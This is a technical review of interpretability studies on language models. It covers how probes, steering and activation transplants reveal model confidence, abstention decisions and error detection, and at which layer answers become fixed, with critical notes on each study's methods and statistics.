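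In the GPT-2 experiments on "nurse" and "man", researchers set the mediator to a chosen value. Here, researchers only measured the mediators after steering, so the split also assumes that nothing else affects both the mediators and the decision. Adding question difficulty to the analysis raised the confidence share to 71%, so difficulty is an unlikely source of error, but the overlap with the outcome remains. A better test would be to steer Gemma in the four-answer prompt, measure confidence there, and check whether the change predicts abstention in the five-option prompt.

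Phase 2 measures confidence separately from the decision but does not manipulate it, while Phase 3 manipulates the vector but measures confidence with the same probabilities that produce the decision.

### Predicting a decision before the request

The same study found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even when the analysis included log-probability confidence. To find out what stated confidence adds, Kumaran separated the answer from the decision about it. A model answers a question, then rates its confidence in another prompt. A later prompt shows the model its answer and asks it to choose A to give the answer to a user or B to abstain.

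Kumaran trained two linear probes on the post-answer vector of Gemma 4 31B, recorded before the model received any request to decide. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other whether Gemma would later abstain. For comparison, Kumaran also trained probes at the last token of the question, before the answer options.

| Position | AUROC for the later decision | AUROC for correctness |
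|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Post-answer position | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The post-answer figure for the decision, from layer 38, is about 0.12 higher than the prediction from Gemma's two stated ratings and its log-probability confidence combined. The vector therefore contains information about the coming decision that these three measures lack. Most of this information appears only after the model has read the options and the answer.

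The weight vectors of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This is limited evidence for two separate signals, because random directions would also be nearly perpendicular, and the correctness probe was only moderately accurate, so its weights contain considerable noise.

The trials formed two clusters along the decision direction. The smaller one contained 15.7% of them, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly categorical decision that exists before the request. The AUROC figures come from held-out trials, but the paper does not say whether the clusters do too. If the probe was fitted to the same 2,000 trials, overfitting would account for some of the separation between the clusters.

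### Steering with the part specific to stated confidence

Kumaran then tested whether stated confidence has its own effect on the decision. One steering vector, v, was the difference between the mean post-answer vectors of trials with high and low stated confidence. Another, w, was the same difference for log-probability confidence. In layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4, their cosine similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48. Kumaran removed the shared part:

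v(specific) = v − (v · ŵ) ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The result is perpendicular to w. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the part specific to log-probability confidence.

Pushing towards low confidence along the part specific to stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Pushing along the part specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often it abstained, so both parts affect the decision.

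Kumaran left Gemma 3 out of this test because its two vectors were too similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 32. Removing the shared part from one would have left only 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.80²), compared with 84% at a similarity of 0.40. The smaller the remainder, the more of it may be noise from the particular trials used to compute the means.

Kumaran built the vectors from the post-answer position but added them at the last token of the decision prompt, where Gemma chooses between A and B. Later layers at that token evidently respond to a direction found after the answer, but this does not show that Gemma normally uses that direction from the post-answer position when it decides. Adding the vector at the post-answer position and letting attention carry it forward would test this. The added vector was also fairly large, at 12% of the residual stream vector's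 length, which Kumaran chose as the smallest setting that had a reliable effect.

### Recognising a wrong answer

Judging whether an answer is correct, yes or no, is closer to evaluating it than to deciding whether to show it to a user. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

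The study measures error detection with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it accepts nearly all of them or nearly none. The rounded shares above give a d′ of about 1.6, and the paper reports 1.67.

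For a restoration test, d′ is therefore a better measure than a change in confidence. Garbling the answer in the prompt pushed Gemma strongly towards "no", so a patch that only pushed it back towards "yes" would look like a recovery in the logits. A patch raises d′ only if it makes Gemma treat right and wrong answers differently.

In the sample of 1,000 questions for the restoration test, garbling the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer vector at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89:

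(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74%

Restoring activations at the neighbouring control position had no effect at any layer, although probes could predict the verdict from that position. Restoring them at the last answer token recovered all of the lost d′ at layer 15, and restoring them at the last prompt token did so at layer 35. These results are consistent with information passing from the answer through the newline to the verdict.

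The evaluation can also reach the decision without passing through the newline. Mean-ablating the newline's vector in an undamaged run changed d′ by at most 0.06, although the same ablation had disrupted Gemma's confidence rating. Ablating the last answer token at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and ablating both positions lowered it to 0.31, so the newline's information matters when the answer token's is missing. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two positions carry the evaluation redundantly, but ablating the answer token may also remove the answer that Gemma is judging.

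### An earlier answer that shifts the next one

A previous "yes" or "no" can change a later decision even if the model never chose it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this in 22 models with pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". The program inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured the effect on the second:

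coupling = log-odds of yes after "Yes" − log-odds of yes after "No"

The two conversations differed in a single token. In 21 of the models, switching it changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the change was 71 points.

For each question, Armstrong subtracted the vector at the "No" token from the one at the "Yes" token, then averaged these differences across questions and topics. This gave one shared direction g for each model and layer. The ablation sets the vector's component along g to its average value m in ordinary text:

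h ← h − (h · g − m) g

With g scaled to length 1, this leaves everything perpendicular to g unchanged. Ablating g across a band of layers and at every position left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. Ablating a random direction left 75 to 106% in the 19 instruction-tuned models. The result was about the same whether the model would have answered a question with high or low confidence when asked it alone, so it does not depend on near-certain second answers.

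The direction does not simply make models repeat their earlier answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely in only 19% of the pairs. Some of the negative effects may be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby. That cannot explain the results for a version of Qwen3 4B. Its share of positive effects rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt described an assistant instead of a survey respondent, although the questions and inserted answers were the same.

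In some models, g also carries part of a general tendency to say yes or no, so it is not specific to earlier answers. In Qwen3 1.7B, ablating g reversed 28% of the answers to questions asked on their own, and 40% when Armstrong left the first token of the text untouched to reduce other damage. In 14 of the instruction-tuned models, at least 91% of these answers did not reverse, so g is more specific to earlier answers in those models.

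### A causal direction that the answer does not express

A model's yes/no output can also conflict with information that a probe recovers from its vectors. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used questions whose text contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, a linear probe trained only on commonsense items recovered the answer supported by the text with at least 96.9% accuracy in every model. The models' own yes/no answers were right only 35 to 52.5% of the time. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and size made little difference.

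The answer format made a large difference. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26.3% when asked in ordinary words whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% when choosing between two labelled arrows pointing in opposite directions. The model can evidently use the information in the text, at least when the format presents the two directions as alternatives.

Ding and Zhang found that removing the causal direction from the vector at layer 27 eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's output distributions for a question and its reversed version. Removing a random direction increased the difference by only 0.7%. The causal direction therefore affects the output, but pushing the vector along it changed yes/no accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it is not a simple switch between yes and no.

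Replacing the whole vector had a much larger effect. On the 42 questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had got wrong, transplanting the last token's layer-27 vector from a matched commonsense question corrected 57.1%. This is weak evidence about causal reasoning, because the model has only 28 layers and a transplant so close to the end largely imposes the donor's answer. Since all 42 answers were wrong, donors that produced "yes" or "no" at random would correct about half of them. The random control scored well below 57.1%, so the transplant did more than disturb the model, but it may have supplied the right word without making the model use its own information about the cause.

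Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction label is partly confounded with the format of the question, and they rely on stricter items to rule out format as the explanation for the probe result. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the probe and the yes/no answers were both right on all of these items. The stricter items therefore support the claim that the probe reads causal direction, but they do not reproduce the gap between the probe and the model's answers.

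### An evaluation of the answer or a readiness to stand by it

Kumaran led both the error-detection study and the commitment study. The first describes the post-answer state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, while the second describes it as a readiness to commit to the answer that is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. The two usually go together, since it makes sense for a model to commit to answers it evaluates as good. They differ if something changes the readiness to commit without changing how good the answer appears.

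The main behavioural argument for readiness compares two AUROC scores for the same confidence measure:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

Kumaran calculated this gap in eight models, using several datasets, prompts and rating formats. The average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for log-probability confidence.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness less well because some answers given with 70% confidence are wrong. Kumaran therefore removes the part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence can predict. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset without reasoning, the remainder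 still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing.

This makes it unlikely that stated confidence adds much accurate information about the answer, but it could still reflect an inaccurate evaluation. For example, if a model overrates answers that contain familiar names, its evaluation will predict its decisions but not whether its answers are correct. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being accurate, and claims only that stated confidence is more closely tied to the model's commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is true.

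The probe scores of 0.94 and 0.66 have the same ambiguity. The model makes the later decision itself, but it may not know the facts that determine correctness. Without those facts, no evaluation could reveal every error to it, so a large difference between the two scores is compatible with either account.

Better evidence for evaluation comes from answers that Gemma did not choose. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues presented several kinds of answer to the same 1,929 questions, each labelled as a candidate's answer:

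| Answer shown | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 31% | 2.57 |
| A clearly wrong answer on the same topic | 11% | 3.07 |
| An unrelated answer | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma's verdicts followed the plausibility of the answer even when it had not committed to an answer earlier. It accepted its own errors most often. Those errors were also the wrong answers Gemma had treated as most likely, so an evaluation based on the same knowledge would tend to miss them. A simple bias toward its own answers is a less likely explanation, because the label did not identify any answer as Gemma's.

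The post-answer vector also contains some information about whether Gemma can correct an error. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, a probe on this vector predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for stated confidence, answer log-probability and the strength of the verdict combined. If the vector held only a readiness to stand by the first answer, it probably would not predict whether the second was right. The effect is modest, however, and this probe was trained separately from the one that predicts the verdict, so the vector could hold both an evaluation and a readiness to commit.

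A probe score from the post-answer vector correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's later yes/no verdict, but only at 0.46 with correctness. The researchers had trained the probe to predict that verdict, so the higher correlation is unsurprising and is only weak evidence for readiness.

The interventions are better evidence of whether the vector matters than of whether it holds an evaluation of the answer or a readiness to accept it. Restoring the vector after the answer has been garbled brings back the verdict that Gemma would have given, with whatever accuracy that verdict had. This would happen in either case. Steering Gemma 4 shows that the part specific to stated confidence can change a decision to commit, but an evaluation would also change that decision.

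Armstrong found that inserting a one-word answer the model did not choose shifts its next decision, so commitment can influence a decision without evaluation. This does not show that the post-answer state in Gemma works this way. Ding and Zhang found that the form of a question can change a yes/no verdict while the evidence in the text stays the same, which is a reason not to treat the verdict as a direct measure of an internal evaluation.

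The effect of prompt wording limits the readiness account. When Kumaran repeated the decision phase without the warning that it is better to be safe than sorry, abstention generally fell, from 72% to 35% in GPT-4o. The warning comes after the answer, so it can change the decision but not the post-answer vector, and that vector therefore cannot hold the final decision. At most, it holds a provisional readiness that later instructions can override, which is hard to distinguish from an evaluation that the model compares with a threshold.

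Moving the instruction to the start of the prompt would help to test whether the post-answer vector represents readiness or an evaluation of the answer. One version of the prompt could warn of a heavy penalty for wrong answers and another could mention no penalty, with the same question and answer in both. If the vector represents readiness, it should differ between the two versions, and transplanting it from the penalty version into a neutral prompt should make the model more cautious. An evaluation of the answer should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

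## The layer at which an answer becomes fixed

Researchers can repeat an intervention at every layer to find how far up the network an answer still depends on the vector at a particular position. Once changing that vector no longer changes the output, the answer is fixed with respect to that position. It may not be fixed overall, because an answer can stop depending on one position and start depending on another at about the same depth.

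### Two positions with opposite patterns

Suppose the recipient prompt is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the donor prompt is "What is the capital of France?" Replacing the vector at "Italy" with the one from "France" after an early layer makes the model answer "Paris", because later positions receive information from the French vector. If the replacement happens after a late layer, the model still answers "Rome", because those positions have already received the information they use from the Italian vector.

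At the last position, the pattern reverses. Both prompts end with the same token, so the two vectors start out identical, and an early transplant has almost no effect. The layers after the transplant still get "Italy" from the recipient's text. In the late layers, the donor's vector already contains the answer, so transplanting it changes "Rome" to "Paris".

| Depth of the transplant | At the country's name | At the last position |
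|---|---|---|
| Early | Paris | Rome |
| Late | Rome | Paris |

The results at the ends of both columns are guaranteed, because replacing the embedding of "Italy" is the same as editing the prompt, and the final vector at the last position determines the output. There must therefore be a transition at each position, and an experiment can only show where it occurs and how sharp it is. The two transitions may occur at different layers, because information about the country may move to tokens between its name and the last position in early layers and reach the last position several layers later.

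Ben-Artzy and Schwartz made the transplant at the country's name in three 2023 models with 32 layers each, using pairs of countries whose names have the same number of tokens. In every model, the answer matched the transplanted country when the transplant was made before a clear transition point, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and matched the original country when it was made later.

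In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested both positions on one task by steering instead of transplanting. Their prompts had the form "Two months from January is", where the answer is March. At the input word, they added the average vector for another month, such as February, minus the average for January, which should shift the answer to April. At the last position, they added the difference between the average vectors for two predicted months. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, steering at the input word worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and steering at the last position worked mainly in the final third. Steering the number of months gave the same early pattern, so the result does not depend on the input and the answer both being months.

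*Context Is King* (2026) includes a control that transplants the donor's vector one token away from the name it should replace. In roughly the first fifth of the network, this misplaced vector still changed the answer. By about 45% of depth, only a transplant at the name itself changed it, and by about 70% the answer was settled. A successful early transplant therefore shows that the vector identifies a word, but not that the model has already connected that word to its role in the question.

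### Freezing and scrambling the earlier text

Swapping one country tests how the answer depends on a single word. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also intervened on the vectors at all positions before the last one at once. In one set of runs, they froze these vectors at layer k. In two others, they replaced them at layer k with noise of the same length, either random vectors or the original vectors with their entries shuffled, and ran the later layers normally. The last position can still draw information from the frozen vectors, but after the noise replacement it has only the information it received in earlier layers.

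The researchers used four tasks. The models named the capitals of 194 countries, answered 1,000 questions from the SQuAD test set, each about a given passage, and summarised 100 news articles. These models did badly at arithmetic, so for that task they used Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, to add and subtract two or three single-digit numbers.

| Task | Performance with frozen text | Performance with noise |
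|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Normal from about layer 16 in all three models | Normal only in about the top 30% of layers |
| Arithmetic | Close to normal from layer 16 | Close to normal only in the top 10% of layers |
| Passage questions | Normal from layer 20 in Llama 2 7B, 25 in Yi 6B and 30 in Mistral 7B | Normal from layers 25 to 27 in Llama 2, never fully in the other two |
| News summaries | Normal from about layer 20 in Llama 2, slightly below normal in Mistral | Well below normal in Llama 2 and Mistral |

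Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. The capitals task fits this description best. Accuracy was close to chance with noise at too low a layer, then rose abruptly as the noise moved to higher layers. In arithmetic, it rose steadily. Freezing the numbers halfway up the network did little harm, so Llemma had finished processing them by then, but the last position kept drawing information from them almost to the last layer.

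The researchers also skipped the attention blocks from layer k upwards. This had about the same effect as shuffled vectors on every task except arithmetic, where accuracy fell to chance wherever the skipping began. The arithmetic result is surprising because noise in the top 10% of layers did little damage. Skipping attention also removes the last position's attention to itself, which may explain the difference.

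An answer that stays the same when noise is added no longer depends on the earlier text, but the model may not have computed it yet. For example, the vector at the last position could encode "Italy" and "capital" before later feed-forward blocks convert them into "Rome".

### One prompt's request and another prompt's story

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a way to separate the question from the answer in the last position's vector. Each of their prompts contains a short text and a request for one item from it. Suppose the donor asks for the city in a story set in Cusco, while the recipient asks for the main character's name in a story about Christopher in Valencia. A transplant at the last position can then have three outcomes, which appeared at different depths in the 32-layer Pythia 2.8B:

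| Layer of the transplant | What the model outputs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | The recipient's own answer | Christopher |
| 15 to 16 | The answer to the donor's request from the recipient's story | Valencia |
| After 27 | The donor's own answer | Cusco |

Neither run would output "Valencia" without the transplant. General damage would not reliably produce it, and it cannot have come from the donor, whose story never mentions Valencia. At layers 15 and 16, the model gave this combined answer as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The vector must therefore have encoded what to look up, and the later layers retrieved the answer from the recipient's text.

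The success rate of the combined answer jumped from zero to its maximum between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model works out the request in a single layer. They suggest that it processes the request over several layers at the question's tokens, and that attention then copies the result to the last position. A sudden change at one position can therefore result from gradual processing at others.

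The pattern extended beyond Pythia and stories. The researchers tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 datasets, including translation, factual recall and programming. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the combined answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The pattern also held when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector represents the meaning of the request and not just its wording or position.

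The Italy and France prompts cannot reveal this middle stage because both are requests for a capital. A transplant that carried only the request would leave "Rome" unchanged and seem to have no effect. When the prompts contain different requests, researchers could mistake a change in the request for a change in the model's evaluation. For example, if the donor prompt is "Is this answer wrong?" and the recipient prompt is "Is this answer right?", a transplant could flip "yes" to "no" by changing the question while the model's evaluation stays the same.

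### A reported threshold at two-thirds of depth

*We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026) reports a sharp transition in the effect of swapping residual stream vectors between runs, one layer at a time. It occurred at 62 to 71% of depth in three small models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Swaps at earlier layers barely affected the output, while swaps from the transition onward flipped it and greatly changed the margin between the candidate answers. This pattern is expected at the last position.

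Three controls did not produce this transition: random vectors of matched length, the run's own vectors, and vectors written to shuffled positions. These results make it unlikely that a programming error or the disturbance from intervening caused the transition. They do not show that an answer first appears at the threshold, because the transplants in Pythia flipped the output by carrying a request rather than an answer.

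This small study appeared on Zenodo, an open repository that does not review the work it hosts. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so each is about 8% of its depth, and the range from 62 to 71% is about one layer wide in that model. The study checked that the threshold was stable across patch strengths and random seeds only in the two larger models, both of which have fewer than 3 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that the transition happens late in these models, but it only weakly supports a rule for predicting the layer in others.

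The change was less abrupt in a much larger model. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped vectors between two contexts of the same ambiguous word. In all three models, late swaps influenced the output far more than early ones, but in Qwen 2.5 32B, which has 64 layers, the influence built up gradually. A transition that takes several layers would look much more abrupt in a 12-layer model.

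Reading the vectors without changing them gives a different picture of when answers settle. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, followed 9,000 runs, made up of 3,000 multiple-choice questions in each of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. At every layer, the method computes logits for the options from the current vector, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a margin δ(l), which is positive when the correct option is ahead. Its change from one layer to the next is

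g(l) = δ(l+1) − δ(l)

and its absolute value |δ(l)| measures how far the answer is from flipping. The code for *The Shape of Wisdom* judges stability over the last eight layers and requires a margin of at least 0.3 there, which between two options means odds of about 1.35 to 1.

The runs in the largest group were unstable but ended with the correct answer. In models with 28 to 32 layers, the last eight layers begin at 71 to 75% of depth, just above the reported threshold for swaps. In many correct runs, the margin was therefore still narrow or changing sign at a depth where the swap study suggests the answer should be fixed.

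The two results are compatible because they measure different things. After a transplant, the remaining layers still process the donor's vector, so it can be enough to determine the final answer even if the margin computed directly from it is still small or has the wrong sign. The comparison is also indirect, since the studies used different models and tasks.

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found that the middle layers of 17 models often favour the wrong answer before later layers correct it. To check this, Deng transplanted vectors from the middle layers into a neutral prompt, where they made the model produce the wrong word. For some questions, the answer still depends on the last few layers. When Deng suppressed what the last 15% of layers add in a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions about who did what to whom, 29.3% of answers flipped in the third of the questions where the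 middle layers had favoured the wrong answer most strongly, compared with 3.4% in the third where they had favoured it least.

Margins computed from the middle layers can also mislead. For Llama, the lean towards the wrong answer was 0.72 when read directly but only 0.023 in the transplant test. The unembedding is designed for the final vector, so it may give inaccurate readings of vectors from lower layers. This could also explain some of the instability in Rana's runs.

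### How a gradual change can flip an answer

A sudden flip in the output does not require a sudden change in the vectors. Let the margin between the two capitals be

m = z(Paris) − z(Rome)

and suppose the vector at the last position moves in equal steps from one that leads to "Rome" to one that leads to "Paris". The table shows two ways in which the later layers could respond, with invented numbers.

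| Share of the distance covered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with an even response | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Margin with an uneven response | −5 | −4.8 | −4 | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 1% | 1% | 2% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Most likely answer in both cases | Rome | Rome | Rome | Paris | Paris | Paris |

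If the response is even, nothing sudden happens inside the model, and the answer flips between 40% and 60% only because the model outputs whichever word has the higher logit. A sweep that records only the chosen word cannot distinguish an even response from an uneven one. The large shift in margin in the swap study helps here, because it suggests that either the later layers respond unevenly or the vectors themselves change abruptly.

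Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found uneven responses in models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. They took the last-position vectors A and B of two prompts after the first layer and inserted a mixture into the run of the first prompt:

h = A + α(B − A)

The experiment varied α from 0 to 1 over 50 values and measured how far the model's final vector shifted. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The final vector hardly changed while α was near 0 or 1, but it changed sharply in between. The logit difference between the two predicted words followed a similar curve.

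Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Moving the vector within a region barely changes the output, but a small step across the boundary changes it a lot. Two similar prompts, one about a cloud of "mist" and the other about a cloud of "dust", gave a nearly straight line instead, probably because both vectors lie in the same region. The jumps were sharper in larger models and with more training, while in untrained models the output changed almost evenly as the vector moved.

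Stable regions could explain a sharp transition in a layer sweep. As the donor and recipient runs gradually diverge, the donor's vector may cross into another region between one layer and the next. This is an inference, because Janiak and colleagues varied the mixture at a fixed layer rather than varying the layer. Most of their evidence also comes from the first layer. At layer 7 of Qwen2 1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, so the explanation may not apply to the Gemma models in the confidence experiments.

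In other cases, the vectors do change abruptly. Rana later rewrote the paper around 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer, Rana averaged the last-position vectors of the questions to which the model gave that answer, and checked whether the vectors of new questions were closest to the average for their own answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was true of 32% of the new questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15.

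Rana then took questions that the models had answered wrongly and shifted the residual stream vector by the average vector for the right answer minus the average for the wrong one. At layers before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. After the jump, the success rate increased with depth and reached 83 to 97% at 90% of the model's depth, compared with 2 to 4% for random shifts of the same length. The size of the shift alone does not explain the failures at earlier layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a shift of 17% of the vector's length corrected 36% of the wrong answers at the layer of the jump, while a shift of 44% corrected at most 4% at earlier layers.

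Here, the readable information jumped in one layer, while the effect of the intervention grew over many. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* claims nearly the reverse, that vectors evolve continuously while control over the answer switches suddenly. Haim and McNamee did find a sharp transition in their interventions and a slower reorganisation of the vectors. The methods may account for some of the disagreement, because a full transplant copies the donor's whole vector, whereas Rana's shift adds only an average difference between two answers.

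### Why there is no single depth for all tasks

The answers to the same questions can become fixed at very different depths in models of similar size. In Rana's study, the jump came at 47% of depth in Llama 3.1 8B, 62% in Gemma 2 9B and 71% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A rule based on the range from 62 to 71% would have placed the jump at least five layers too high in Llama.

The layer also depends on the task. In most of the models Variengien and Winsor tested, transplanting the request worked best at earlier layers when the task was simply to continue a repeated pattern. Llama 2 70B was an exception, with the best layer between 39 and 43 of 80 for every task. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that, within a multi-token answer, the first token needs more layers than the rest.

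A sweep at one position can miss information that does not depend on any single position. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* used prompts that show a task through examples. In Llama 3.2 3B, a transplant at one position did not transfer the task at any of the 28 layers, although probes could identify the task there perfectly. Replacing the vectors at the outputs of all the examples at once transferred it in up to 96% of trials at layer 8, about 30% of the way through the model.

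In Gemma 3 27B, the range from 62 to 71% of the model's depth would correspond to layers 38 to 44. Kumaran and colleagues found two peaks in the effect of steering on stated confidence, both at lower layers, so an experiment confined to that range would have missed them.

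## Transplants between runs while text is being generated

Each token a model generates becomes part of its input. A transplant that changes one word therefore also changes the input for every later token, and the transplant's effect on the final answer depends on everything the model generates in between.

### Two routes to later tokens

During generation, the program caches the keys and values for every position and layer so that it does not have to recompute earlier positions. Attention uses the keys to compute its weights, and it mixes the values together. A patched vector can influence later tokens by changing the next token, which then becomes part of the text, or by changing cached keys and values that attention uses at later positions.

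Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a case where only the key-value cache could carry the effect of an edit. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. Adding a fixed amount to one feed-forward neuron in layer 29, at the last position before the answer, changed the answer to 15. Both answers start with the token "1", and the researchers removed the edit before the model processed that token, so the two runs differed only in their cached keys and values when the model chose the second digit. Swapping the cached keys and values for the edited position in layers 30 to 35 between the runs also swapped the second digits. This shows that the cache can carry such an effect, but not that it often decides an answer, because the preferred answer changed in only this one of 199 tested conditions, and 17 and 15 were nearly tied before the edit.

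The opposite test transfers only text. *Thought Branches* (2025) gave a reasoning model questions that included a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. It then copied the opening sentences of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The new run computes its own vectors, so the hint can influence it only through the copied words.

Code for patching during generation also has to apply the patch only at the intended steps. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) restricts its patch to the pass over the prompt, because otherwise the program would also write the stored vectors onto every generated token. The effect of repeated patching could then look like the lasting effect of a single patch.

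### Correct and false answers from the same prompt

Because a language model samples tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that replacing a single token with another probable one can redirect the rest of the text. Akarlar used such splits to find donor and recipient runs with identical prompts, which removes the differences in topic and wording that complicate transplants between questions.

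The study drew 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. It labelled each completion correct, hallucinated (false) or other by searching for listed words. A prompt counted as split if it produced at least two correct and two false completions, and 27 prompts (44.3%) did. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" led to Naypyidaw in 3 completions and to Yangon, the former capital, in 17. Prompts with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", split most often. The paper's summary gives 13 split prompts of this kind, but its full list has 12, which matches the total of 27.

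Before the first token is generated, all runs of a prompt have identical vectors. One step later, the average predictions of the correct and false runs differed sharply for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar interprets this as an early commitment to one trajectory across generated tokens. But by then the runs have different input text, for example the start of "Naypyidaw" in one and the start of "Yangon" in the other, so their predictions were bound to differ. The jump shows when the texts diverged, but it doesn't show when the model made an internal decision.

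The first token does not always settle the answer, either. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47% of the wrong answers, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer. In about 80% of these cases, it chose such a token and went wrong afterwards, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". These figures probably overstate how often the models had the right answer available, because the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer even though "Adam" also begins the wrong one.

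### Corrupting and repairing a run

Akarlar ran three transplant trials on each of eight of the split prompts, for a total of 24 trials per layer. Each trial replaced the vector at the first generated token with one from a run of the other kind, then let the model continue. The table shows the best layer in each direction, followed by the controls, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Donor | Recipient | Result | Interval | Trials |
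|---|---|---|---|---|
| False run, same prompt (layer 20) | Correct run | 87.5% became false | 69.0–95.7% | 24 |
| Correct run, same prompt (layer 24) | False run | 33.3% became correct | 18.0–53.3% | 24 |
| Correct run, different prompt | False run | 12.5% became correct | 5.9–24.7% | 48 |
| Another false run, same prompt | False run | 12.5% became correct | 4.3–31.0% | 24 |
| None | New run of the prompt | 10.4% were correct | 4.5–22.2% | 48 |

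Akarlar explains the difference with attractors, a term from dynamical systems for states that draw in nearby states and hold them. On this account, false answers act as an attractor that a run enters easily but leaves only with sustained intervention. The patching results support this: patching layer 20 at one step repaired 12.5% of false runs, while patching it at four successive steps repaired 33.3%.

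The evidence that repair works is weak. The 33.3% repair rate at layer 24 differs from the rate for new runs (p = 0.025), but the difference from the rate for donors from other prompts is less clear (p = 0.056). Neither p-value accounts for layer 24 being the best of 28 layers. The paper also labels its controls as layer 20, where the repair rate in the sweep was only 20.8%.

The best layers may be no better than the others. If every layer had the same true rate, equal to the average, chance alone would produce a maximum of at least 87.5% in about half of corruption sweeps and at least 33.3% in about half of repair sweeps. Later measurements at layer 20 and the same step support this. The corruption rate was 58.3%, and three measurements of the repair rate gave 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%.

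The effect of patching more steps is similarly uncertain. With four steps, the number of repaired runs rose from 3 of 24 (12.5%) to 8 of 24 (33.3%), but Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.17 for this difference. Corruption also rose, from 58.3% to 75.0%, so patching more steps seems to increase both repair and corruption.

Averaged over all 28 layers, about 68% of correct runs became false and 16% of false runs became correct. This gap does not depend on the choice of layer.

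### Does the asymmetry need an attractor?

Generic damage could produce the same gap. The model needs specific information to name Myanmar's capital correctly, and if a run loses that information, the model may name the better-known city instead. Almost any disturbance could then corrupt a correct run, but only a donor with the right information could repair a false one.

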